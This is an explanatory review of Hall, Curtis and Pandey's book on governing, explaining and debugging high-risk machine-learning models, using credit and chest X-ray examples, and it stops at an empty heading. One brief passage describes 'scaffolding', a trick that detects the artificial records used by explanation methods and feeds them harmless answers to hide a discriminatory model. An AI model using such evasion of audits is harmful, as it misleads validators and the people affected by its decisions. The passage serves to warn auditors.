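# "Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications" by Patrick Hall, James Curtis and Parul Pandey

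## What the book is, and the governance it asks for

*Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* is a 466-page handbook by Patrick Hall, James Curtis and Parul Pandey on how to build, test and govern machine-learning models. High-risk applications are uses in which a model's mistakes can seriously harm people, such as lending, hiring, medicine and policing. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Lenders use such rules to decide who gets credit, and hospitals use them to help read scans. O'Reilly Media published the book in April 2023 for working data scientists, the people who build these models.

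According to his *Curriculum vitae*, Hall built machine-learning products at the software companies SAS and H2O.ai, and in 2019 co-founded BNH.AI, a small Washington law firm specialising in the legal and technical risks of AI. He was still its principal scientist in 2023, and taught at George Washington University. According to the biographies in the Chinese edition (2025), Curtis was a quantitative researcher at Solea Energy, working on statistical forecasts to help decarbonise the US power grid. Pandey, a data scientist, had also worked at H2O.ai.

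Agus Sudjianto, then head of model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, wrote the foreword, which also appears in the 2025 Japanese edition, *高リスク分野のための機械学習*. He describes how banks and their regulators refined how they manage model risk after the 2008 financial crisis, and regrets that few industries outside banking and other regulated fields have done the same. Much of the book is an attempt to bring the banks' practices to other industries.

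### How the book is laid out

In a talk for Fiddler AI, *Machine Learning for High Risk Applications with Parul Pandey*, Pandey described the book as two halves, one of ideas and one of Python code. The table of contents has three parts: five chapters of ideas, six of worked code and a short conclusion. Each technical idea has at least one accompanying code chapter.

| Subject | Idea chapter | Code chapters |
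|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1 | none |
| Explaining models | 2 | 6 (credit), 7 (X-rays) |
| Finding and fixing errors | 3 | 8 (credit), 9 (X-rays) |
| Bias | 4 | 10 (credit) |
| Security | 5 | 11 (credit) |
| Closing advice | 12 | none |

The credit examples use a public data set on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. It has 23 inputs for each customer, including credit limit, age and several months of bills and repayments. It also records whether the customer defaulted the following month, which about 22% did. The X-ray examples use public chest images from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and the task is to tell lungs with pneumonia from healthy ones.

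Both tasks call for a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, usually by giving each case a probability. The builder fits the model to some of the records, the training data, and holds back others, the test data, to check how well it does on cases it wasn't trained on. Accuracy can be misleading, because a model that predicted repayment for every Taiwanese customer would be right 78% of the time but useless to a lender.

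For the credit task, the book relies mostly on XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions ("was the last payment late?") that ends in a number, and XGBoost builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier trees. For the images, the book uses the programming library PyTorch to train a neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights.

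### The procedure, from forecast to incident

In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, the authors want governance to start before training, with designers writing down how a system could fail. They define an AI incident as any outcome of a system that could cause harm, whether the system failed on its own, was attacked or was misused. The quickest way to predict failures is to search the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of past cases, because harm already caused by a similar system is a strong warning. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users sent it racist and sexual messages, the bot learned from them, and Microsoft had to shut it down after sixteen hours and 96,000 tweets. The Korean company Scatter Lab later repeated many of the same mistakes with a chatbot called Lee Luda.

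Where there is no precedent, designers have to ask who could suffer (including people who never use the system), what those people could lose, and when and how. The designers are responsible for this step. For a high-stakes system, though, Hall, Curtis and Pandey think the board of directors should probably oversee the list of possible harms, and they want every senior decision-maker to know the consequences of being wrong.

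The next step is to rank models by materiality, which bank risk managers define as the probability of a harm multiplied by the loss it would cause. In an invented example, a model with a 5% yearly chance of losing $2 million has a materiality of $100,000, and one with a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million has a materiality of $500,000. The second model gets closer scrutiny even though it is much less likely to fail. Models at the bottom of the ranking need only automated tools and a light check. The ranking is only as reliable as the two estimates behind it, and for a new kind of system the probability is mostly guesswork. Hall, Curtis and Pandey don't say who should be responsible for the ranking. For the related practice of impact assessment, they prefer independent staff, because teams who assess their own systems are tempted to play down the harm.

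The people who build a model document it by filling in a standard template as they work, and they put their names on it. The template covers the model's intended uses, data sources and algorithm, the tests for quality, discrimination and security, and the plans for monitoring, appeals, audits, later changes and incidents. The finished document can be hundreds of pages long for an important model. The authors suggest that smaller firms start with model cards and datasheets, which are short, standard summaries of models and data sets.

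The model then goes through what banks call effective challenge, in which qualified people who did not build it, and who have the power to change or stop it, try to break it. Banks arrange this as three "lines of defence". The first is careful developers, the second is technical validators, and the third is auditors, who check that everyone followed the process. Hall and colleagues add that firms should not judge validators by the speed targets they set for developers, since that rewards approving models without proper scrutiny. They also say the technical permission to release a model should pass from the data scientists to product managers, testers, lawyers or executives as the release approaches.

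Somebody has to monitor a model from its release until it is retired, because conditions change from those in the training data as competitors arrive, tastes change or a pandemic starts. An up-to-date inventory lists every model in use and the person answerable for each. Users should be able to appeal wrong decisions, and staff should be able to override them.

The last step is an incident response plan, adapted from computer security, for when things go wrong anyway. It has six phases: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Preparation includes a tabletop rehearsal, with questions such as who has the authority to take the system offline and what would stop working if they did. Eradication may mean temporarily replacing a discriminatory model with a trusted set of fixed rules. A specific person has to own the plan. For small firms that cannot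 afford the other measures, the book singles out the incident plan as a cheap and effective control.

One executive, often called the chief model risk officer, oversees all of it, and that person's pay may depend on how the models perform.

Chapter 12, *How to Succeed in High-Risk Machine Learning*, returns to the attitude behind the procedure. Hall, Curtis and Pandey accept that "moving fast and breaking things" may suit buggy social apps and simple games, but point out that nobody built safe passenger jets that way. The chapter's headings cover who takes part in a team's decisions, the difference between science and engineering, how to judge published claims, the use of outside standards, and "commonsense risk mitigation".

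This governance is expensive, and Hall, Curtis and Pandey admit that only large organisations can do all of it. Their main example of what happens without it is Zillow, which bought too many houses.

### Zillow

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to resell at a profit. It priced them with the help of its Zestimate, a machine-learning estimate of a home's value. Hall and colleagues tell the story mainly from Bloomberg's reporting. At first, local agents also priced each home, and a team of experts vetted every offer. Zillow phased out the experts to make offers faster. When the Zestimate lagged behind a fast-rising market in early 2021, the company intervened to make its offers more attractive. It was soon buying nearly 10,000 homes a quarter, more than its staff and contractors could renovate and sell. It stopped making offers in October 2021. On 2 November it wrote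 down the value of its homes by more than $500 million, and it announced about 2,000 layoffs, a quarter of its workforce.

Hall, Curtis and Pandey draw four lessons from Zillow's home-buying business: have experts in the field check the model, forecast how it can fail, increase oversight as the stakes rise, and prepare for large-scale failures. They admit that they don't know what governance Zillow had, but they are less careful about the size of the loss. Zillow's shares fell from about $120 to about $40 in a year, erasing over $30 billion in market value, and they concede that the home-buying business cannot explain all of it. They later write that the affair "looks like a $30 billion AI incident", though the half-billion-dollar write-down is a safer estimate.

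The Zillow case also doesn't fit neatly with its first lesson, which Hall, Curtis and Pandey sum up as "keep humans in the loop". By their own account, people at Zillow decided to make the offers more generous. The company seems to have lacked someone with no stake in growth and enough authority to say stop. The case therefore supports effective challenge more than human review as such.

### Where the procedure comes from, and its legal anchors in late 2026

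Most of these steps come from SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Hall, Curtis and Pandey recommend its 21 pages as a quick way to learn the field. They quote its warning that "even with skilled modeling and robust validation, model risk cannot be eliminated", and conclude that incidents are bound to happen, so they add the incident plan.

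The other anchor is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions (map, measure, manage and govern), and each chapter in the book's first part opens with a table that matches the chapter's headings to the framework's subcategories. The two anchors are related. In *Exploring the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) with Patrick Hall* (2024), an episode of the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, Hall said the framework rests in many ways on bank practice, so a large US bank would have little to change. He also praised NIST for having no profit motive. Hall is involved in this field himself, as he does research for the framework on a grant and advises companies on AI risk.

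On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but it is less strict. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not complying. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

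The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. It therefore still covers a large bank's XGBoost credit model, but not a language model doing the same job. American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out the hardest questions alone. The OCC has since filled part of this gap. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its new official term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that it creates no new duties for banks. Still, it includes measures familiar from the book: an inventory, accountable executives, testing in proportion to the consequences, and plans for suspension and recovery.

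NIST's framework remains voluntary and is under revision. According to a notice above NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House directed the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Some subcategories in the book's tables may change when the new version comes out.

The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when the book appeared, but its documentation template already drew on the proposal's annexes. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its central duties do not apply yet. Cooley reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the uses that got more time. According to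 Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, and the delay is partly meant to allow technical standards to be ready first.

So a data scientist who wants to persuade a reluctant employer to adopt the book's procedure has less help from regulators than its first readers might have expected. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply, but the data scientist has to argue for most of the procedure on its merits, at least until the European requirements take effect.

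### Does governance need blame?

Hall doubts that merits are enough. In the same 2024 interview, he criticised what he called Google's "blame free culture" and said that "you don't have real governance unless someone is blamed when things go wrong". He asks his students in an exam who is actually responsible if everyone is responsible, and the answer he wants is no one. The book's first chapter includes a similar argument that if nobody's job is at stake when a system fails, perhaps nobody in the organisation really cares whether it is safe.

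Aviation is a counterexample, because international rules on air accident investigation make prevention the sole aim and rule out apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if they report it promptly. These protections exist because investigators need to know what the crew saw and did, and people who expect punishment leave things out. Software operations teams adopted the idea. In its 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, Google recommends "blameless postmortems", written reviews in which teams look for the causes of an outage in systems and procedures and give each repair a named owner.

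Hall states his claim too strongly. Airlines are among the most tightly governed businesses, and they have worked with no-blame investigations for decades. The book presents transport investigators as the model for learning from AI incidents. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, which makes sense only if fear keeps people quiet. According to later Bloomberg reporting that the book cites, Zillow told its pricing experts to stop questioning the algorithms, and more fear for their jobs would hardly have made them speak up.

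The disagreement is partly about wording. Hall explained that people sign their documentation so that "when something goes wrong we know who to call". That describes ownership, which a blameless review also needs. US airlines must name an accountable executive for safety, and the regulator that forgives honest reports can also ground their fleets. Many technology companies have adopted the forgiveness without any outside authority that could stop their operations. Hall himself said the change would need "a stick", which he expected to come from the Federal Trade Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission, not NIST. A team that follows the book could keep the named owners and the independent power to stop a release, and still run its incident reviews the way accident investigators do.

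## Building and explaining the example models

Validators can only challenge a model if they can find out how it reaches its scores. Chapters 2 and 6 cover this and distinguish explanation from interpretation, which people often treat as synonyms. In chapter 6, *Explainable Boosting Machines and Explaining XGBoost*, Hall, Curtis and Pandey define an explanation as a detailed, low-level description of a complex process, and an interpretation as a high-level account that puts something in context and draws on what a person already knows. A list of 23 numbers showing how much each input moved a customer's score is an explanation, while "She has been behind on her card for months and will probably miss the next payment too" is an interpretation. The authors consider interpretation a much higher bar, which technical methods alone rarely reach.

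A decision can be explained and still be unacceptable. Chapter 2, *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, closes with Britain's "A-level scandal" of 2020. School-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades from teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. The formula lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days. Hall, Curtis and Pandey describe the model as explainable and highly documented, but its decisions as unaccountable. A good pupil could find out exactly why she had lost a grade, but the reason could be her school's poor past results rather than her own work.

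### From straight lines to boosted trees

The credit example starts with a simple model and adds complexity one step at a time. The first model is a penalized regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. The penalty discourages large weights during training. In the book's version, the elastic net, it equals

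λ [α Σ|bⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σbⱼ²]

where the bⱼ are the weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a higher α pushes more of the weak weights to exactly zero. The builder tries many values of both and keeps the pair that predicts best on held-back records.

Hall's public notebooks on the same data give an idea of how such models behave, though their figures are not the book's. In one, Hall (2020) fitted a penalized regression to 19 inputs, leaving out sex, education, marital status and age. The latest repayment status had by far the largest weight, and each further month of delay multiplied the odds of default by about 1.7. This constant multiplier is easy to interpret but crude, because going from no delay to one month raises the odds by the same factor as going from seven months to eight.

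A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve, so the predicted risk can jump when a payment is two months late and then level off. Reviewers can still plot every curve, but they have to check its whole shape instead of a single number, and a curve may fit noise where records are scarce.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, adds terms for pairs of inputs:

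g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here, E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default, and g converts it to log-odds. b₀ is the starting value, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for two inputs together, such as credit limit and latest payment. Without the last sum, the formula describes a GAM, and if every curve is also a straight line, it describes the regression.

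*Explainable Boosting Machine*, from the documentation for the free InterpretML software, describes the training as a cyclic form of boosting. The program fits a very small tree to each input in turn and repeats the cycle many times, correcting a little of the remaining error at each step. Adding up all the trees for an input gives its curve. The program also searches for the most useful pairs of inputs to include. A validator can check a prediction by reading one value off each plot and adding them up, without a separate explanation method. However, the surfaces for pairs are harder to understand than the curves, and a model with only single and paired terms misses patterns that depend on three inputs at once.

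XGBoost can learn those patterns because each of its trees can split on several inputs in turn. The sum of a hundred such trees is too hard to follow, so Hall, Curtis and Pandey restrict the model with monotonicity constraints, which are rules that the prediction may only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. XGBoost rejects any split that would break a rule, and it limits the values further down the branches so that later splits can't break it either. A lender can then promise that a longer delay never lowers anyone's predicted risk if the other inputs stay the same. The constraint fixes only the direction of the effect. To find its size for a particular customer, the lender still needs a post hoc explanation, which is a summary of the trained model's behaviour that a separate method computes.

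### Training the constrained model

Hall (2017) trained a constrained XGBoost model in an early notebook. He randomly split the 30,000 customers into 20,946 for training and 9,054 for testing. He set the direction of each constraint by the sign of the correlation between the input and default, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. If it was positive, the predicted risk could only rise or stay the same as the input increased, and the reverse applied if it was negative. XGBoost kept adding trees until the test score had gone 50 rounds without improving.

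The notebook's test AUC was 0.781, meaning that Hall's model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 78% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The 0.781 figure is slightly inflated because Hall used the test customers to decide when to stop training and included them when calculating the correlations.

Setting directions by correlation is also a weak method. Age has a correlation of only 0.014 with default, and the oldest bill −0.005, yet Hall forced both to act in one direction, so a bigger bill could never raise a customer's predicted risk. Hall explained that wealthy customers may run up large bills and pay them reliably. He constrained sex and marital status in the same way, even though their numbers are only labels. In another notebook, Hall (2019) noted that a traditional US lender would keep demographic inputs out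 of the model and use them only to test for discrimination.

O'Reilly's table of contents lists this topic as "Steps Toward Causality with Constraints". That heading only makes sense if the directions of the constraints come from knowledge of lending. A direction taken from the training data only repeats a pattern in that data, which may be an accident of sampling.

The 2020 notebook shows roughly what each restriction cost on this data. Its AUCs on held-back customers were:

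| Model in the notebook | AUC |
|---|---|
| Penalized regression | 0.730 |
| Boosted trees with constraints | 0.778 |
| Boosted trees without constraints | 0.786 |

Constrained trees scored nearly 0.05 higher than regression, and removing the constraints added less than 0.01. That last gain isn't all due to removing the constraints, since the unconstrained model also used more inputs. Hall then made up payoffs for the lender: a gain of 20,000 for accepting a customer who pays, a loss of 20,000 for rejecting one who would have paid, and a loss of 100,000 for accepting one who defaults. With these payoffs, the estimated profit on the 9,054 customers rose from 7.9 million with regression to 12.4 million with constrained trees.

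### Looking inside the boosted trees

Partial dependence shows the average effect of one input. The builder sets that input to the same value for every customer, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In Hall's first notebook, the average predicted risk was 26.7% with every credit limit set to 10,000 New Taiwan dollars. It fell to 21.5% at 208,000 and levelled off at 19.0% above 700,000. Very few customers had limits above 500,000, so there is little evidence for the averages in that range.

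Averages can hide large differences between customers. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) repeats the calculation for one customer at a time. For a fairly risky customer in the notebook, raising the limit from 10,000 to 59,500 cut the predicted risk from 48% to 34%. For the riskiest customer, even the highest limit only lowered it from 96% to 93%. Hall recommends plotting the average and individual curves together, because divergence between them is a sign that the average is misleading.

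A surrogate tree is a small decision tree trained to predict the complex model's scores instead of real defaults. Reviewers can read it as a flow chart, but it only approximates the complex model, so they need to know how closely the two sets of scores match before they rely on it.

Shapley values divide one customer's prediction among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For example, an invented customer has a late payment and a low credit limit. The predicted risk is 0.22 if the model has neither fact, 0.50 with only the late payment, 0.26 with only the credit limit, and 0.60 with both.

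| Order | Late payment adds | Credit limit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Credit limit first | 0.60 − 0.26 = 0.34 | 0.26 − 0.22 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The two shares add up to 0.38, exactly the difference between 0.60 and 0.22. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and v(S) is the prediction with only the inputs in S. With 23 inputs there are more than eight million sets, so direct calculation is slow. Tree SHAP, a faster method for tree models, takes advantage of the trees' structure.

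US lenders must give reasons when they reject an application, and Hall takes these from the inputs with the largest Shapley values. For the riskiest customer in his test data, the most recent payment, which was three months late, added 1.53 to the log-odds. The next largest contribution was 0.51, from an older payment that was seven months late. Age ranked seventh and marital status tenth, which is another reason to keep such inputs out of a lending model.

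### How Shapley values mislead

In that notebook Hall called Shapley values "likely the most accurate known local variable importance method" for trees. He was more cautious by the time of the book, and chapter 6 has a section headed "Problems with Shapley values".

In the invented case, the late payment's share is 0.31, but removing the late payment would lower the risk by 0.34, from 0.60 to 0.26. This gap can be much larger with many inputs, so a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different calculation.

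Another problem is that a model usually can't run with an input missing, so the method has to fill in a value. If it uses values from random customers, it creates customers who couldn't exist, such as one with a tiny credit limit and an enormous bill. If it uses only values that fit the customer's other details, an input that the model ignores can get a share of the score because it is correlated with one the model uses. Kumar and colleagues described this dilemma in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The comparison group also matters, because the reasons a customer scores worse than the average customer may differ from the reasons she scores worse than people the lender accepted.

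Later theoretical work found more serious problems. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, Shapley-based methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how a prediction would respond to a change in an input. In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), Huang and Marques-Silva constructed classifiers for which Shapley values attribute more of the prediction to an irrelevant input than to a relevant one. These results don't show how often such failures occur in credit models, but they do mean that the plausibility of a list of reasons is no evidence that the list is right.

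Dishonest builders can also exploit the method. Hall and his co-authors warned in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) that explanations can be a "faulty safeguard" for harmful black boxes, models whose workings nobody can inspect. One trick, called scaffolding, wraps a discriminatory model in code that recognises the artificial records an explanation method creates and gives them harmless answers.

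*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) concludes that builders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Hall and colleagues argue that combining explainable models with post hoc explanation avoids many of the pitfalls. This is partly true of a constrained model. The constraint guarantees that a longer delay can't reduce the predicted risk, so a reviewer doesn't need a Shapley plot to check the direction, but the sizes of the Shapley values remain as doubtful as before. An EBM avoids more of the pitfalls, and where it is nearly as accurate as XGBoost, it is the better choice for a lender who has to give reasons.

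### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The best evidence on monotonic constraints comes from *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), in which an independent economist compares boosted trees with and without them. Koklev used five public credit data sets and three programs: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Both models in each pair had the same training and test records and the same candidate settings. He constrained only inputs whose direction of effect made economic sense, and measured the loss in performance as the percentage fall in AUC.

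| Data set | Training records | Inputs constrained | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

The losses for individual programs ranged from about zero to 2.9%. On the book's Taiwan data, XGBoost lost 0.8%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.3%, and the other two programs lost 1.2% each. For an AUC near 0.78, a loss of 0.8% is about 0.006. The German test set had only 300 records, too few to detect a difference this small.

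AUC measures only whether riskier customers get higher scores, but a bank that sets interest rates also needs accurate probabilities. On the Polish data, the constraints raised the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, by about 13%. Koklev suggests that so many constraints were too restrictive for so few companies. A team with a small data set should therefore check both AUC and the Brier score before it constrains most of its inputs.

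Koklev also deliberately reversed the constraints. XGBoost's performance loss rose from 0.8% to 5.6% on the Taiwan data and from 0.2% to 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit. Constraints reduce performance only slightly when the builder knows the right directions, but a careless guess can make the model much worse than leaving the input unconstrained would.

His study doesn't settle how much accuracy full explainability sacrifices, since the constrained models were still sums of many trees. InterpretML's developers claim that EBMs are "often" as accurate as the best black-box models, but they are describing their own product. Erickson and colleagues tested EBMs more independently in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets. Well-tuned boosted trees beat EBMs, but not by enough to rule EBMs out where a lender has to justify its decisions.

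The same benchmark includes a newer alternative, neural networks trained in advance for use on any table of data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced the second version of one such network, TabPFN, which was trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the labelled records to predict the missing labels without any further training. It beat tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 records, and *TabArena* also found such models strongest on small data. TabPFN-2.5, from November 2025, accepts 50,000 records, enough for the Taiwan data.

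XGBoost, which the book compares with explainable models, is therefore no longer the most accurate option, at least for small tables. The new models are also much harder to explain, because each prediction depends on a large network and on all the records in the table. A lender should still try one as a benchmark. If it beats the EBM by a wide margin, the EBM is missing an input or a combination of inputs, which the builders can look for.

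### The chest X-ray classifier

Chapter 7, *Explaining a PyTorch Image Classifier*, applies the same ideas to the pneumonia example. Builders can't use a readable sum of curves for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A well-known Kaggle dataset for this task contains 5,863 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, according to AMD's *Model Training for Pneumonia Detection*. Nearly three times as many images show pneumonia as don't, so accuracy alone is misleading here too.

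The chapter therefore deals with the imbalance before training. Common remedies are to show the network the rarer class more often or to penalize mistakes on it more heavily. The authors then crop the images and augment the data with slightly altered copies so that the network doesn't memorize the images. After training and evaluating the network, they generate explanations with Captum, a PyTorch library for explaining models.

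These explanations are mostly saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that affected the result. Occlusion methods cover one patch of the image at a time with grey and record how much the predicted probability drops. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Occlusion is easier to understand but slow, and the grey patches may distort the prediction because the training images had none.

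A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong. A training course from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) quotes research finding that some saliency methods are independent of both the model and the data. To test for this, researchers scramble the network's weights and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it was mostly tracing outlines in the picture. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial that uses a small pneumonia classifier, also tests whether the maps are stable and whether they reveal a shortcut, which is a clue that predicts the label but is unrelated to the disease.

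Shortcuts are a danger with X-rays. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a pneumonia classifier on images from two US hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those systems and 0.82 on images from a third system. Networks could also identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the frame. Since one hospital had far more pneumonia cases, recognising the hospital was a good way to predict the diagnosis. A saliency map can expose this error by highlighting a marker in the corner, which is probably the best use for such maps. A map that highlights the lungs is much weaker evidence that the network has learned to detect pneumonia, because the network may be responding to something else in that area.

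Hall and colleagues see networks with an explanation built in as "the best hope for truly explainable results". Their main example is ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and bases its score on the similarities. A radiologist can look at the matched pairs and disagree with them. The network may measure similarity differently from the way a radiologist judges it, so the matches need testing too.

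Chapter 9, on debugging, opens with the discovery that accurate image networks are easy to fool and can, with high confidence, classify pictures that mean nothing to people as familiar objects. The chapter covers data quality and leaks, software tests and sensitivity to altered images. A leak occurs when information from the test data gets into training, for example when one scan of a child is in the training set and another is in the test set. The test score then partly measures how well the network has memorised that child's scans. Checking for patient numbers that appear in both sets would reveal this leak, which a saliency map would not show.

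## Testing a model for errors, bias and attack

Leaked scans would have raised the X-ray network's test score, so a model with a good score still needs more testing. In chapter 8, *Selecting and Debugging XGBoost Models*, Hall, Curtis and Pandey call the usual performance measures inadequate for judging how a model will behave in use. They cite a paper by 40 researchers at Google and elsewhere on "underspecification", in which several models do equally well on the test data but behave differently in real use. According to chapter 3, *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance*, AUC gives almost no information about discrimination, privacy harms or security. The remedy is model debugging, which *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) describes as the art and science of understanding and fixing a model's problems.

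### Changing one input at a time

In sensitivity analysis, a tester alters inputs and records how much the prediction changes. The input of most concern in the credit model is PAY_0, the data set's name for the latest repayment status. It is −1 for a customer who paid in full, 0 for one who carries a balance without being late, and otherwise the number of months the payment is late.

In a course notebook, Hall (2020) tested a boosted-tree model by altering the data for the customer it rated safest, a 42-year-old man with a high credit limit who had been paying off at least 50,000 New Taiwan dollars a month. The model predicted a 3.8% risk that he would default. When Hall changed only the latest payment to two months late, the predicted risk rose to 58.9%. Changing the man's sex barely affected it. Hall called the jump problematic but concluded that the model "appears stable" on the four checks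 he had made, though he admitted that four are far too few.

In his notebook on the constrained XGBoost model, Hall calculated partial dependence for PAY_0. The average predicted risk was 17.6% with PAY_0 set to 0 for every customer, 26.1% at one month late and 55.7% at two months, and it stayed flat from there to ten months. Few customers were more than two months late, so the model had little data to learn from beyond that point.

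A big jump at two months isn't a mistake in itself, because about 71% of the test customers who were two months late did default, and many banks count a loan as in default at 90 days. But most people who fall two months behind have shown other signs of trouble, and the safest customer had shown none. His 58.9% is largely a guess because the data includes hardly anyone like that.

The same test exposed a more obvious bug. When PAY_0 was left blank, the average prediction was 16.5%, lower than the 17.5% for customers who had paid in full. The training data had no blanks, so the model had not learned that a missing payment record might indicate a higher risk of default.

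### The simulated recession

Chapter 8 also stress-tests the model by altering the data to simulate a recession. In a test like this, the tester picks the inputs that a downturn would affect, such as late payments, worsens them for a plausible share of customers, and compares the new predictions with the old ones.

Hall's PAY_0 calculation is a crude version. He measured error with log loss, which is −ln(p) for a customer who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who paid, where p is the predicted probability of default, so confident mistakes increase it the most. Changing PAY_0 from 0 to two months late for everyone raised the average log loss for customers who had paid from 0.17 to 0.81. However, Hall left the outcomes unchanged, and many of those customers would have defaulted in a real recession, so the increase shows how strongly the model would react to a recession but not how accurate it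 would be.

The data set is also an odd baseline for a recession test. It dates from 2005, when Taiwan was entering a credit-card debt crisis, so its 22% default rate already reflects bad times for borrowers.

### Searching for absurd results

Testing one input at a time misses strange combinations, so Hall tried 10,000 combinations of four payment inputs on one fairly risky customer, whose credit limit was 40,000. The predicted risk of default ranged from 2.7% to 60.9%. Some of the lowest predictions depended on payments of more than 500,000 against a bill of about 19,000. But for customers who were far behind, even payments above the credit limit did not lower the predicted risk, although Hall points out that a customer who pays that much can't technically default.

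He then ran the model on a million rows of random values. One row described a 14-year-old with large negative bills, and the model returned a default risk of 30%. A tree model produces a number for any input, so the lender has to check that an input is possible before scoring it.

### Finding where the errors fall

A residual is the error on a single case, and residual analysis is the search for patterns in these errors. In *Residual analysis for model debugging*, Hall (2019) flagged customers as likely defaulters if the constrained model gave them a probability of default above 25%. This correctly flagged 1,207 defaulters and missed 779, but it also flagged 1,192 customers who went on to pay. Splitting the results by PAY_0 shows which customers were wrongly flagged.

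| Latest repayment status | Customers who defaulted | Good payers flagged | Defaulters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance carried, not late | 12.1% | 3.7% | 85.7% |
| One month late | 32.5% | 77.1% | 7.0% |
| Two months late | 70.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Three months late | 74.8% | 100% | 0% |
| All test customers | 21.9% | 16.9% | 39.2% |

For anyone at least two months late, the other 22 inputs made no difference to the decision. A higher cutoff would spare some of these customers, so the cutoff is partly at fault. The top row may matter more in a recession, when people with clean records lose their jobs. The model already misses six in seven defaulters with clean records.

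Hall found 502 customers whom a penalized regression classified correctly and the boosted trees got wrong, and he suggested blending the two models. That count means little without the number of customers that only the trees classified correctly, and the trees had the lower log loss overall (0.426 against 0.461).

Hall also trained small decision trees to predict the model's residuals, one for customers who paid and one for those who defaulted. The trees explained about 89% of the variation, which he took as a sign that the model was missing information. But for customers who paid, the residual is −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability of default, so the tree for that group mostly reproduced the model's own predictions. It can still provide readable rules for referring doubtful cases to a person, as Hall suggests.

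### Repairing the over-reliance on PAY_0

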